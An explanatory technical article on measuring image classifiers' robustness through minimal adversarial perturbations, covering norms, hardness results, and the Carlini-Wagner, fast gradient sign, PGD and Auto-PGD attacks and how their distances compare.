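# Carlini-Wagner and other gradient-based attacks as measures of the smallest adversarial perturbation

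## Measuring how far an input is from being misclassified

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that has been altered slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. The alteration is often too small for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues first pointed out such images in 2013. For a given model and image, the size of the smallest alteration that causes a wrong answer is called the *minimal distance*, and researchers use it to measure how robust the model is around that image. The minimal distance is hard to compute, so in practice people estimate it with attacks, which are programs that search for a small change that works. One of the best known is the Carlini-Wagner attack, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced to test a defence that had stopped earlier attacks.

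### The problem

An image classifier receives a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), one per pixel for greyscale images and three per pixel for colour. It computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The *margin* is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest other logit. If a network gives "cat" a logit of 7, "dog" 4 and "frog" 1, it predicts "cat" with a margin of 3. If a change to the image pushes the margin for "cat" below zero, the prediction changes.

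The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where that switch happens. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the points where their logits are equal, though a tie only matters for the prediction where no third class has a higher logit.

Most attacks search for the boundary using a *gradient*, which lists how fast the margin (or a similar score) rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Because the gradient is a local slope, it is reliable for tiny changes and less so for bigger ones.

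With x for the image and δ for the change, the minimum-norm problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to: the prediction for x + δ differs from the prediction for x, and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. Some versions of the problem, such as the one in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), require the new prediction to differ from the true label rather than from the model's original prediction. This makes no difference for an image the model classifies correctly, but an image it already misclassifies has distance zero. An *untargeted* attack accepts any new class, while a *targeted* one aims at a class the attacker chooses. The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima.

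The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of the change. Four are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the altered pixels.
- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

A minimal distance means very little without a stated norm, because the choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is smaller. Brightening every pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image by 0.1 produces a change of 784 in ℓ0, 78.4 in ℓ1, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. Turning one pixel from black to white produces a change of 1 in all four. The brightening is therefore the smaller change in ℓ∞ and the larger one in the other three norms. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly matches what people perceive as similar, and they decline to pick a best one.

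### The one case with a formula

If the margin is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the decision boundary is flat, and the minimal distance is exactly the margin divided by the *dual norm* of the weights. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other.

Take two pixels with weights 3 and 4 and a margin of 10, and ignore the limits on pixel values for the moment.

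- In ℓ2 the dual norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 10/5 = 2. The best change lowers the pixels by 1.2 and 1.6.
- In ℓ∞ the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 10/7, about 1.43. Both pixels fall by that amount.
- In ℓ1 the dual norm is the larger weight, 4, so the distance is 10/4 = 2.5. The whole change goes into the second pixel, where each unit buys most.

At exactly these distances the two logits tie, and any step further changes the prediction. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the proof, which needs only Hölder's inequality. A change δ shifts the margin by w·δ, and the inequality limits this shift to at most the dual norm of w times the norm of δ. Reducing a margin m to zero therefore requires a change of at least m divided by the dual norm of w, and some change of exactly that size is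 always enough.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin and weights, so the nearest boundary may not belong to the runner-up, and the margin alone is a poor measure of distance. For example, a rival 10 points behind with a dual norm of 5 is at distance 10/5 = 2, while a rival 12 points behind with a dual norm of 10 is at distance 12/10 = 1.2.

The limits on pixel values can also increase the distance. With the same weights of 3 and 4, a margin of 2, and pixel values of 0.5 and 0.3, the ℓ1 formula gives a distance of 0.5, all of it from lowering the second pixel. But that pixel can only drop by 0.3, so the first pixel must drop by about 0.27, and the true distance is about 0.57. Finding this distance is still an easy optimisation problem for a linear classifier.

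### Why deep networks have no such formula

Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When the set of units that output zero is fixed, the network is linear. The input space therefore splits into many flat-sided regions, and the formula above applies inside each region with that region's own weights.

This gives an exact answer if the image is in a large enough region. Croce and colleagues compare the distance from the image to the edge of its region with the distance to the decision boundary implied by the region's weights. If the boundary is no farther away than the edge, the distance to the boundary is the true minimum. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound. On ordinarily trained networks, the regions are small and the edge is usually closer, so the method usually gives only a lower bound. Croce and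 colleagues devised a training method that enlarges the regions. On networks trained this way, they could compute the exact minimum for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset.

Outside an image's own region, the decision boundary consists of many flat pieces at different angles, so it can bend overall. Paiton and colleagues measured this curvature near 50 correctly classified test images and found that at every boundary point, the boundary curves towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Training on adversarial examples made the boundary flatter.

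One could in principle check every on/off pattern, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, and complexity theory suggests that no shortcut exists in general. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that checking whether a ReLU network has an input and output within given linear limits is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm for any of them stays fast as the problem grows. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

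In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input within distance ε of x receives a different prediction. Their proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a given logical formula. They give each variable one pixel and set every pixel of the starting image to ½. A pixel above ½ means "true", and anything else means "false". They then build a ReLU network that outputs class 1 if the pixels encode a satisfying assignment and class 0 otherwise, except that the starting image is always in class 0. An ℓ∞ change of up to ½ lets every pixel take any value from 0 to 1, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast exact attack could therefore be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

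Even approximating the smallest adversarial perturbation is hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can certify a lower bound on the minimal ℓ1 distance and guarantee that it is within a factor of roughly ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about nine.

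These theorems concern the worst case. Their proofs use networks built to encode puzzles, and Marro and Lombardi say they did not consider how likely such networks are to arise in natural settings. Exact solvers find the minimum for small trained networks. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how well attacks do on the networks people train.

### Why an attack can only overestimate

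A successful attack produces an image that the model classifies differently from the original. The size of the change, the *attack distance*, is therefore an upper bound on the minimal distance. The minimal distance can easily be smaller, because the attack may have stopped early or reached a more distant part of the decision boundary. The *overestimate* is the gap between the two distances, usually given as a percentage of the minimal distance. For example, an attack distance of 0.8 for a minimal distance of 0.5 is an overestimate of 60%.

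The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the minimal distance, so running a second attack and keeping the smaller result can never make the estimate less accurate. A failed attack gives no bound, since the search may have missed an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner contrast attacks with the opposite approach, which proves a lower bound on the distance at which a change can succeed. Such proofs are sound but much harder to carry out. Without one, an attack distance of 0.8 shows only that the minimal distance is above zero and no more than 0.8.

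### What it means for distances to agree

Saying that an attack "agrees" with the true distances, or with another attack, can mean that the values are equal, that they are linearly related, or that they rank the images in the same order. An example of five images with invented distances shows how much these three kinds of agreement can differ.

| Image | Minimal distance | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
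|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 1.56 | 2.50 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 4.90 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Attack A's estimates are always 50% too high, but they have a perfect linear relation to the true distances and rank the inputs correctly. Anyone who knew the factor could divide the estimates by 1.5 to correct them. Marro and Lombardi similarly argue that an attack that always overestimates by 10% would be as good as an exact one for many purposes. The same distinction between correlation and agreement applies in medical measurement. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of two heart-rate methods that always differ by 10 beats per minute, so their results correlate perfectly but never agree.

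Attack B also keeps the order, but a straight line fits its results poorly. R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for, is only 0.37. Image 4 looks almost as hard to attack as image 5, although image 4's true distance is about a fifth as large.

Attack C is excellent by the first two standards. It overestimates by about 4% on average, and its R² is above 0.999. But it reverses the order of the first four images, so Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the orderings and runs from −1 to 1, is exactly 0. The true gaps between those four images are about 2%, smaller than most of the attack's errors. Image 5 is so far from the rest that it alone produces nearly all of the R².

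If an attack's distances exactly equaled the minimal distances, the two sets would also have a perfect linear relationship and rank the images in the same order. A perfect linear relationship with a positive slope would be enough to guarantee the same order. Approximate equality or a nearly linear relationship does not guarantee the correct order for images whose minimal distances are similar. For large networks, the minimal distances are usually unknown, so researchers compare one attack with another, and two attacks that share a weakness can agree closely while both are wrong.

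### Ranking images, models and attacks

The table ranks images under one model, which is necessary for finding out which predictions are fragile. This is the most demanding use of the distance estimates, because the error in each image's estimate matters.

To rank models, a summary over many images is enough. The fullest summary is the *robustness curve*, which gives, for each size ε, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under every change of size up to ε. A correctly classified image counts toward this share if its minimal distance exceeds ε. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves as a replacement for scores at a single ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed that a single ε can mislead because the ranking of two models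 can change with ε. (Both papers plot the share of errors, which is one minus the share defined here.) Risse and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ∞, one trained on adversarial examples and the other with a loss function designed for robustness. At ε = 1/255, the adversarially trained network still classified 62% of images correctly, against 57% for the other network. At 4/255 it was behind, with 32% against 43%, and at 8/255 it had 8% against 27%.

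A curve drawn from attack distances always lies on or above the true curve. If the attack overestimates distances by 5% on one model and 30% on another, the second model looks more robust than it is, and the ranking of the two may be reversed. The curve also doesn't show which image has which distance, so two attacks could produce identical curves by finding the same set of distances for different images.

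When attacks are ranked, the model and images stay fixed, and the attack that finds smaller changes ranks higher. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares each attack's curve with the curve from the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. This is a sensible way to choose an attack, but it does not test whether the top-ranked attack orders images correctly. In the table above, attack C has the smallest average distance, 1.87 against 2.74 for A and 2.98 for B, but it is the only one that gets the order wrong.

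## How the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change

The minimum-norm problem requires the prediction to change. Gradient methods cannot handle that condition directly because the predicted class stays constant over a whole region and then jumps, which leaves no useful slope to follow. Like an earlier attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack replaces the condition with a penalty that shrinks as the image gets closer to misclassification, and it minimises the penalty and the size of the change together.

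### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest ℓ2 change r that moves an image x into a chosen class l. They could not solve that problem exactly, so they solved an easier one:

minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The usual loss here is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to class l. The constant c sets how much distance counts against the loss. L-BFGS is the optimiser, a standard method that estimates curvature from recent gradients, and one version of it can respect limits on the pixels. Szegedy and colleagues ran it for many values of c. (They describe looking for the smallest c that works, but c multiplies the distance in their formula, so the closest success comes from the largest c that still works.)

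This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, or shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss generally isn't convex, so Szegedy and colleagues describe their result as an approximation. They tested the procedure on MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the average change was 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), an ℓ2 length of about 1.6.

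### The objective

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty idea and changed the loss, the optimiser and the treatment of pixel limits. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where f = max(highest other logit − logit of t, 0).

If "cat" has a logit of 7 and the target "dog" has 4, f is 3. It falls to zero when the "dog" logit reaches the "cat" logit, and stays at zero if the "dog" logit rises further. The untargeted version uses the margin of the original class instead, also with a floor at zero. Since c now multiplies the penalty, a larger c gives more weight to misclassification, the opposite of its effect in the L-BFGS attack.

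Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random instances. With an average target class on MNIST, the logit loss always succeeded, with a mean distance of 3.47. The same loss computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time, and 18% of the time for the hardest target class. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its mean distance was about 25% larger, at 4.35. They call cross-entropy the worst performer of the seven, which seems inconsistent with these figures, since three of the losses that use raw probabilities often failed to find an adversarial example.

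A loss based on raw probabilities causes trouble because softmax flattens them when the network is confident. For a loss of this kind, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, around the original image and ½ at the closest adversarial example. The search therefore needs an enormous c to start moving. A few steps later, the gradient is hundreds of thousands of times larger, and the same c moves the search quickly towards misclassification without keeping the distance small.

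Logits work much better because the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, so one value of c can suit the whole path. The correlation was above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A loss built on the logarithm of a probability came close to the logit loss, with a mean of 3.58. This makes sense because the logarithm of a small probability is nearly linear in the logits.

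The margin loss's floor at zero also helps keep the change small, because the loss stops falling once the input reaches the decision boundary. Cross-entropy keeps falling past that point as the network assigns more probability to the wrong class, so minimizing it favors a larger change than necessary.

### Why each image needs its own c

Suppose an image can change in only one direction, by an amount δ, and its margin is 1 − δ. The boundary is at δ = 1, and the attack minimises

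δ² + c·max(1 − δ, 0).

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2δ − c, which is negative until δ = c/2. If c is below 2, the search stops there, short of the boundary at δ = 1, and the attack fails. It stops at 0.5 with c = 1 and at 0.9 with c = 1.8. If c is 2 or more, the slope stays negative all the way to δ = 1, where the penalty reaches zero. Beyond that point only δ² is left, and it grows with δ, so the minimum is at exactly 1 whether c is 2 or 2,000.

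The threshold of 2 is particular to this image. If the margin starts at m and falls by s per unit of change, the boundary is at m/s, and the search reaches it only if c is at least 2m/s². Here are three images whose minimal distance is 1:

| Margin | Minimal distance | Smallest c that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 − 0.1δ | 1 | 20 |
| 1 − δ | 1 | 2 |
| 10 − 10δ | 1 | 0.2 |

An attack with c fixed at 1 would succeed on the last image and fail on the other two, although all three are equally far from the boundary.

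Setting c to a huge number for every image would solve this if the optimiser always found the exact minimum, but gradient descent doesn't. With a huge c, its first steps follow only the penalty, in the direction that lowers it fastest. In an image with thousands of pixels, that direction can lead to a distant part of the boundary. When Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but it made larger changes.

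The best value of c also varies widely on real networks. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best c for each image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of more than 65,000. Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed higher values. This fits the formula above, in which the threshold rises when the boundary is farther away or the margin falls more gently.

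The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that works. In the one-dimensional example, suppose c = 0.5 has failed and c = 4 has succeeded. The midpoint, 2.25, succeeds, so the search moves down to 1.375, which fails. It then moves up to about 1.81, which fails, and to about 2.03, which succeeds. Each trial is a complete optimisation, which ran for up to 10,000 steps in the original experiments.

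Using the smallest c for which the attack succeeds is a rule of thumb. Carlini and Wagner found that in 70% of cases this choice gave a distance within 5% of the best distance over all values of c, and in 98% of cases within 30%. The comparison is only with the best distance the attack itself could produce, so these figures don't measure how far either distance was from the true minimum.

Software libraries have kept the search but sometimes change other parts of the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes an implementation that uses plain gradient descent with a line search for the step size, and stops when c passes an upper limit. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, suggest fixing c to save time. As the table of three images shows, fixing c can make the attack appear to fail on an easy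 image.

### Valid pixels and the optimiser

Every pixel has to stay between 0 and 1. The attack guarantees this by searching over a new variable w for each pixel and setting

new pixel value = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid pixel, and the optimiser does not need to enforce the limits. However, a step in w has less effect on a pixel near black or white. The slope is 2p(1 − p) for a pixel value p, which is 0.5 at mid-grey and about 0.02 at p = 0.01. Pure black would require an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner adjust the scaling slightly.

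Projected and clipped gradient descent are simpler alternatives to the tanh trick. Projected gradient descent takes a normal step and then clips each pixel back into range, which can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipped gradient descent applies the clipping inside the loss, so a pixel that strays far outside the range has zero gradient and can get stuck there. In Carlini and Wagner's test with the logit loss and an average target, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping, so the tanh trick, though the most recognisable part of the attack, showed no advantage over projection.

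The attack uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step for each variable using averages of past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer. In 92% of runs, Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner also describe restarting the search from several random points to lower the risk of getting stuck. These points are drawn from a ball around the image whose radius is the smallest distance found so far.

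### The confidence parameter κ

The full version of the loss has one more setting. Its floor is −κ instead of zero:

f = max(highest other logit − logit of t, −κ).

The loss keeps falling until the target class ties with the highest-scoring other class if κ = 0, or leads it by 5 if κ = 5. People use a positive κ to make the adversarial image fool a second model as well. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on ensemble attacks, reports that high-confidence examples often transfer better and often have larger perturbations. Comments in *l2 attack*, a program for the ℓ2 version, also warn users about the larger distance.

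In the one-dimensional example, κ = 0.5 moves the stopping point from δ = 1 to δ = 1.5 if c is at least 3. The result is still a valid upper bound on the minimal distance, but it is intentionally 50% larger than that distance.

A positive κ can also change how images rank by distance, because the extra distance depends on how steeply the margin falls. Suppose one image has margin 1 − δ at distance δ and another has margin 2.4 − 2δ. Their minimal distances are 1 and 1.2. With κ = 1, the attack distances become 2 and 1.7, so the first image now appears harder to attack. Distance measurements should therefore use κ = 0, as Carlini and Wagner's own did.

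### The ℓ∞ and ℓ0 versions

Replacing ‖δ‖² with the ℓ∞ norm does not work well, because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, gradient descent shrinks the first, but the norm does not penalize the second, which may grow past 0.5. On the next step the two swap roles, and the search can alternate like this indefinitely.

Carlini and Wagner instead set a threshold τ and penalise every change by the amount it exceeds τ:

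minimise c·f(x + δ) + the sum over all pixels of max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again from that solution. It stops at the first failure. Within each round, it starts with a very low c and doubles it until the attack works. Because τ shrinks by 10% at a time, the last success could be up to about 11% above the minimum even if every round were perfect.

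The ℓ0 norm counts altered pixels and has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack uses the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. It first runs the ℓ2 attack on the whole image. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed to the misclassification, and freezes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value. It repeats these steps on the remaining pixels until the ℓ2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example. Choosing pixels by the size of their change alone resulted in 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

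As a shortcut, the program for the L0 version of the attack, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), freezes several pixels per round. The maximum per round grows with the square root of the number of altered pixels, so the program can freeze six at once when 400 are altered.

The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so it can end up changing more pixels than necessary. Suppose the margin is 1 and three pixels matter. Pixel A lowers the margin by 1 per unit of change and has room to change by 1, so changing A alone is enough. Pixels B and C each lower it by 1.2 per unit but only have room to change by 0.5, so neither is enough alone. The best ℓ2 change uses all three pixels and relies least on A, so the attack freezes A. It then succeeds with B and C, but fails when it freezes either of them. It reports two pixels when one would have been enough. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe the resulting set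 as minimal "but possibly not minimum".

Other researchers later extended the ℓ2 version to ℓ1 with the elastic-net attack, which keeps the margin loss and penalises a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2. If the ℓ1 term is set to zero, the objective is the same as in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### The 2016 results

Carlini and Wagner attacked networks that were 99.5% accurate on MNIST and 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, using the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. They also attacked the Inception v3 network on 1,000 images it classified correctly from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They compared their attacks with others, including DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear, and fast gradient sign, which takes one step along the signs of the gradient, as well as its iterative version. For ℓ0, they compared against JSMA, which alters pixels two at a time. The table gives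 the mean distances reported in the final version of the paper. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 distances are for each image's easiest target class, and the ImageNet distances are for untargeted attacks.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| ℓ∞ | Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
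| ℓ∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
| ℓ0 | Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| ℓ0 | JSMA (better of two variants) | 17 | 20 | could not run |

In the first version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner claimed that their attacks found adversarial examples 2 to 10 times closer than earlier attacks did. In the final version, they restricted that claim to ℓ0 and ℓ2 and called the ℓ∞ results comparable to earlier work. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign found changes 15% smaller than the new attack did. Even the narrower claim is a little generous, since DeepFool's mean ℓ2 distance on MNIST is only 1.55 times the new attack's. The largest improvement over the best earlier attack is about 6 times, for ℓ0 on CIFAR-10 with the hardest target class, and a factor of 10 appears only against the weaker JSMA variant.

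The Carlini-Wagner attack was more clearly ahead in reliability, since all three versions succeeded on every image. Fast gradient sign reached an average target class for only 42% of MNIST images and 2% of ImageNet images. The paper averages distances only over successes, which makes an attack look better if it fails on difficult images.

Carlini and Wagner's final results do not include L-BFGS, the attack they built on. They compare their attack with it only indirectly, by saying that DeepFool finds closer adversarial examples than L-BFGS does.

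Two years later, Rony and colleagues repeated the ℓ2 comparison and found a much smaller gap. On CIFAR-10, with the same network architecture, the mean distance was 0.154 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.180 for DeepFool, a difference of 17%. Carlini and Wagner had reported 0.17 and 0.85, a fivefold difference, so most of the change was in the DeepFool result. The most likely explanation is the code, since Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool and Rony and colleagues used one from a public library.

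On ImageNet the order reversed, with 0.47 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.38 for DeepFool. DeepFool failed on 1.5% of those images, but its median was also lower, even though the median counted failures as very large distances. Carlini-Wagner needed about 21,000 gradients per image, and DeepFool needed 41. The 2016 table is therefore best read as a record of which attack implementations were strong at the time.

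### An upper bound, but no guarantee of the minimum

The distance the attack finds is an upper bound on the minimal distance, as with any successful attack, provided that the image still fools the model once it is saved. Image files store 256 brightness levels, and rounding to those levels can move a very slightly changed image back across the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore round every image before they count a success. If the rounded image no longer fools the model, they adjust one pixel at a time until it does, which never failed in their tests.

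The attack is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change. Carlini and Wagner argue that for some value of c, the penalised problem has the same best solution as the original one, but gradient descent may not find it. Suppose the one-dimensional image can also change in the negative direction. Towards the right, its margin is 1 − δ as before. Towards the left, the margin first rises and then drops to zero at δ = −0.6. Gradient descent first moves right and ends at δ = 1 for every c of 2 or more. The true distance is 0.6, so the attack overestimates it by 67%. A random restart far enough to the left would find the closer boundary, but an image with thousands of pixels has far more directions than a few restarts can cover.

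Rony and colleagues found that the attack misses closer examples in practice. They ran Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and their own attack on the same MNIST images and kept the smallest change any of them found for each image. On an ordinary network, this lowered the mean distance only slightly, from 1.396 for Carlini-Wagner alone to 1.378. On a network trained to resist attacks, the mean fell from 2.08 to 1.69, so the mean Carlini-Wagner distance was at least 23% too large.

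## Other gradient-based attacks and how they yield distances

Each step of the Carlini-Wagner attack follows the gradient of a penalty plus a squared distance. Other gradient-based attacks use very similar gradients. They differ from it mainly in how they keep the perturbation small, which also determines where their distances come from.

Rony and colleagues point out that a size limit is easy to enforce, because an attack can project an oversized change back to it. Attacks have no such projection onto the set of misclassified images, so Carlini-Wagner needs a penalty. Fixed-budget attacks set a size limit in advance and search within it for any misclassified image. DeepFool estimates where the decision boundary is and steps straight to it. DDN and Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) raise and lower the size limit as they search.

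### Fast gradient sign, BIM and PGD

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the simplest fixed-budget attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The loss is normally cross-entropy for the correct class, so raising it lowers that class's predicted probability. Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ limit would raise it more, because each pixel contributes most when it moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest ε that changes the classification is therefore the exact minimal ℓ∞ distance (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The paper's hypothesis was that neural networks are also linear enough for this attack to fool them.

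The method computes one gradient, at the original image, and never corrects its direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested it on an Inception v3 network with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At the smallest budget, 2/255, it cut accuracy by half. Accuracy stayed at about that level up to 32/255 and fell close to zero only at 128/255, where people could not recognise the images either. If roughly the same images were still classified correctly at each budget up to 32/255, a search over ε would give them distances above 32/255, however close their nearest boundary was.

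Kurakin and colleagues proposed taking many small steps instead, with a new gradient at each one. This is the basic iterative method (BIM), which appeared as "iterative gradient sign" in Carlini and Wagner's results. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also lists it as I-FGSM. Its update is

next x = P(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)),

where α is the step size and P clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. In the original experiments α was one brightness level out of 255, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε also counted in brightness levels. A budget of 8 levels therefore got 10 steps, enough to reach the edge of the allowed region with a little to spare.

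Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, usually from a random starting point within the budget. Different starts can lead to different adversarial examples, so people often run it from several. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an experiment with 100,000 random starts per image, each run until the loss levelled off. In ℓ2, PGD steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε. PGD also has ℓ1 and ℓ0 versions with their own projections. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for defences.

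### Turning a budget into a distance

A successful PGD run with a budget of 0.1 shows that the minimal distance is at most 0.1. The perturbation it finds is often close to 0.1 even if a much smaller one would have worked, because PGD keeps increasing the loss and doesn't minimize distance. To get a distance for each image, one has to repeat the attack with different budgets and keep the smallest budget that succeeds.

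Binary search is a natural way to find the smallest ε at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds. Starting from the range 0 to 0.3, ten runs narrow the interval to about 0.0003. At 100 steps per run, this requires 1,000 gradient computations. The step size must also change with the budget, since a step that suits ε = 0.3 is far too coarse for ε = 0.01. To compare its own attack with PGD, *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) tried seven PGD step sizes for every budget, from ε down to ε/100.

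Binary search also assumes that an attack that succeeds with one budget will succeed with every larger one. This holds for a perfect attack, because the larger region contains the smaller one, but it can fail for a real attack such as fast gradient sign. Suppose that along the single direction this attack tries, the prediction is wrong for ε between 0.03 and 0.05, correct again up to 0.10, and wrong after that. A binary search between 0 and 0.16 first tries 0.08, which fails, so it searches only larger budgets and converges to 0.10. This is more than three times the smallest successful distance in that direction, 0.03. Trying budgets in increasing order would catch the earlier success if they were spaced closely enough.

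A coarser method gives a robustness curve but no useful distance for each image. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a fixed-budget set of attacks that includes Auto-PGD, at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. If the attacks fail on an image at one budget and succeed at the next, the larger budget is an upper bound on that image's distance, but where the distance falls between the two budgets is unknown.

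Some papers use a single ε for the whole dataset. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used the smallest ε at which fast gradient sign fooled the network on 90% of images. On one MNIST network, the resulting average distance was five times that of the paper's own attack. But this ε was larger than most images needed, and the paper measured distance in ℓ2, although fast gradient sign moves every pixel and is designed for ℓ∞. We can therefore infer little from the factor of five about the smallest fast gradient sign change that would fool the network on a particular image.

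### Auto-PGD

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) argued that ordinary PGD often fails because of its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein found that the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so a run of 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than a short one. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, requires the user to choose only the number of steps.

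Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed region, and carries over a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. In a 100-step run, it has fixed checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, where it can halve the step size. The longer early intervals allow broad exploration, and the shorter later ones allow a finer search. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint increased the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not reduced there. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point found so far.

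The second change is to the loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in. The logit margin avoids this, but its size depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits and negate the result. For logits of 7, 4 and 1, with the correct class highest, this *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) loss is −(7 − 4)/(7 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves it unchanged, whereas the margin grows from 3 to 30. The prediction changes when the DLR loss becomes positive.

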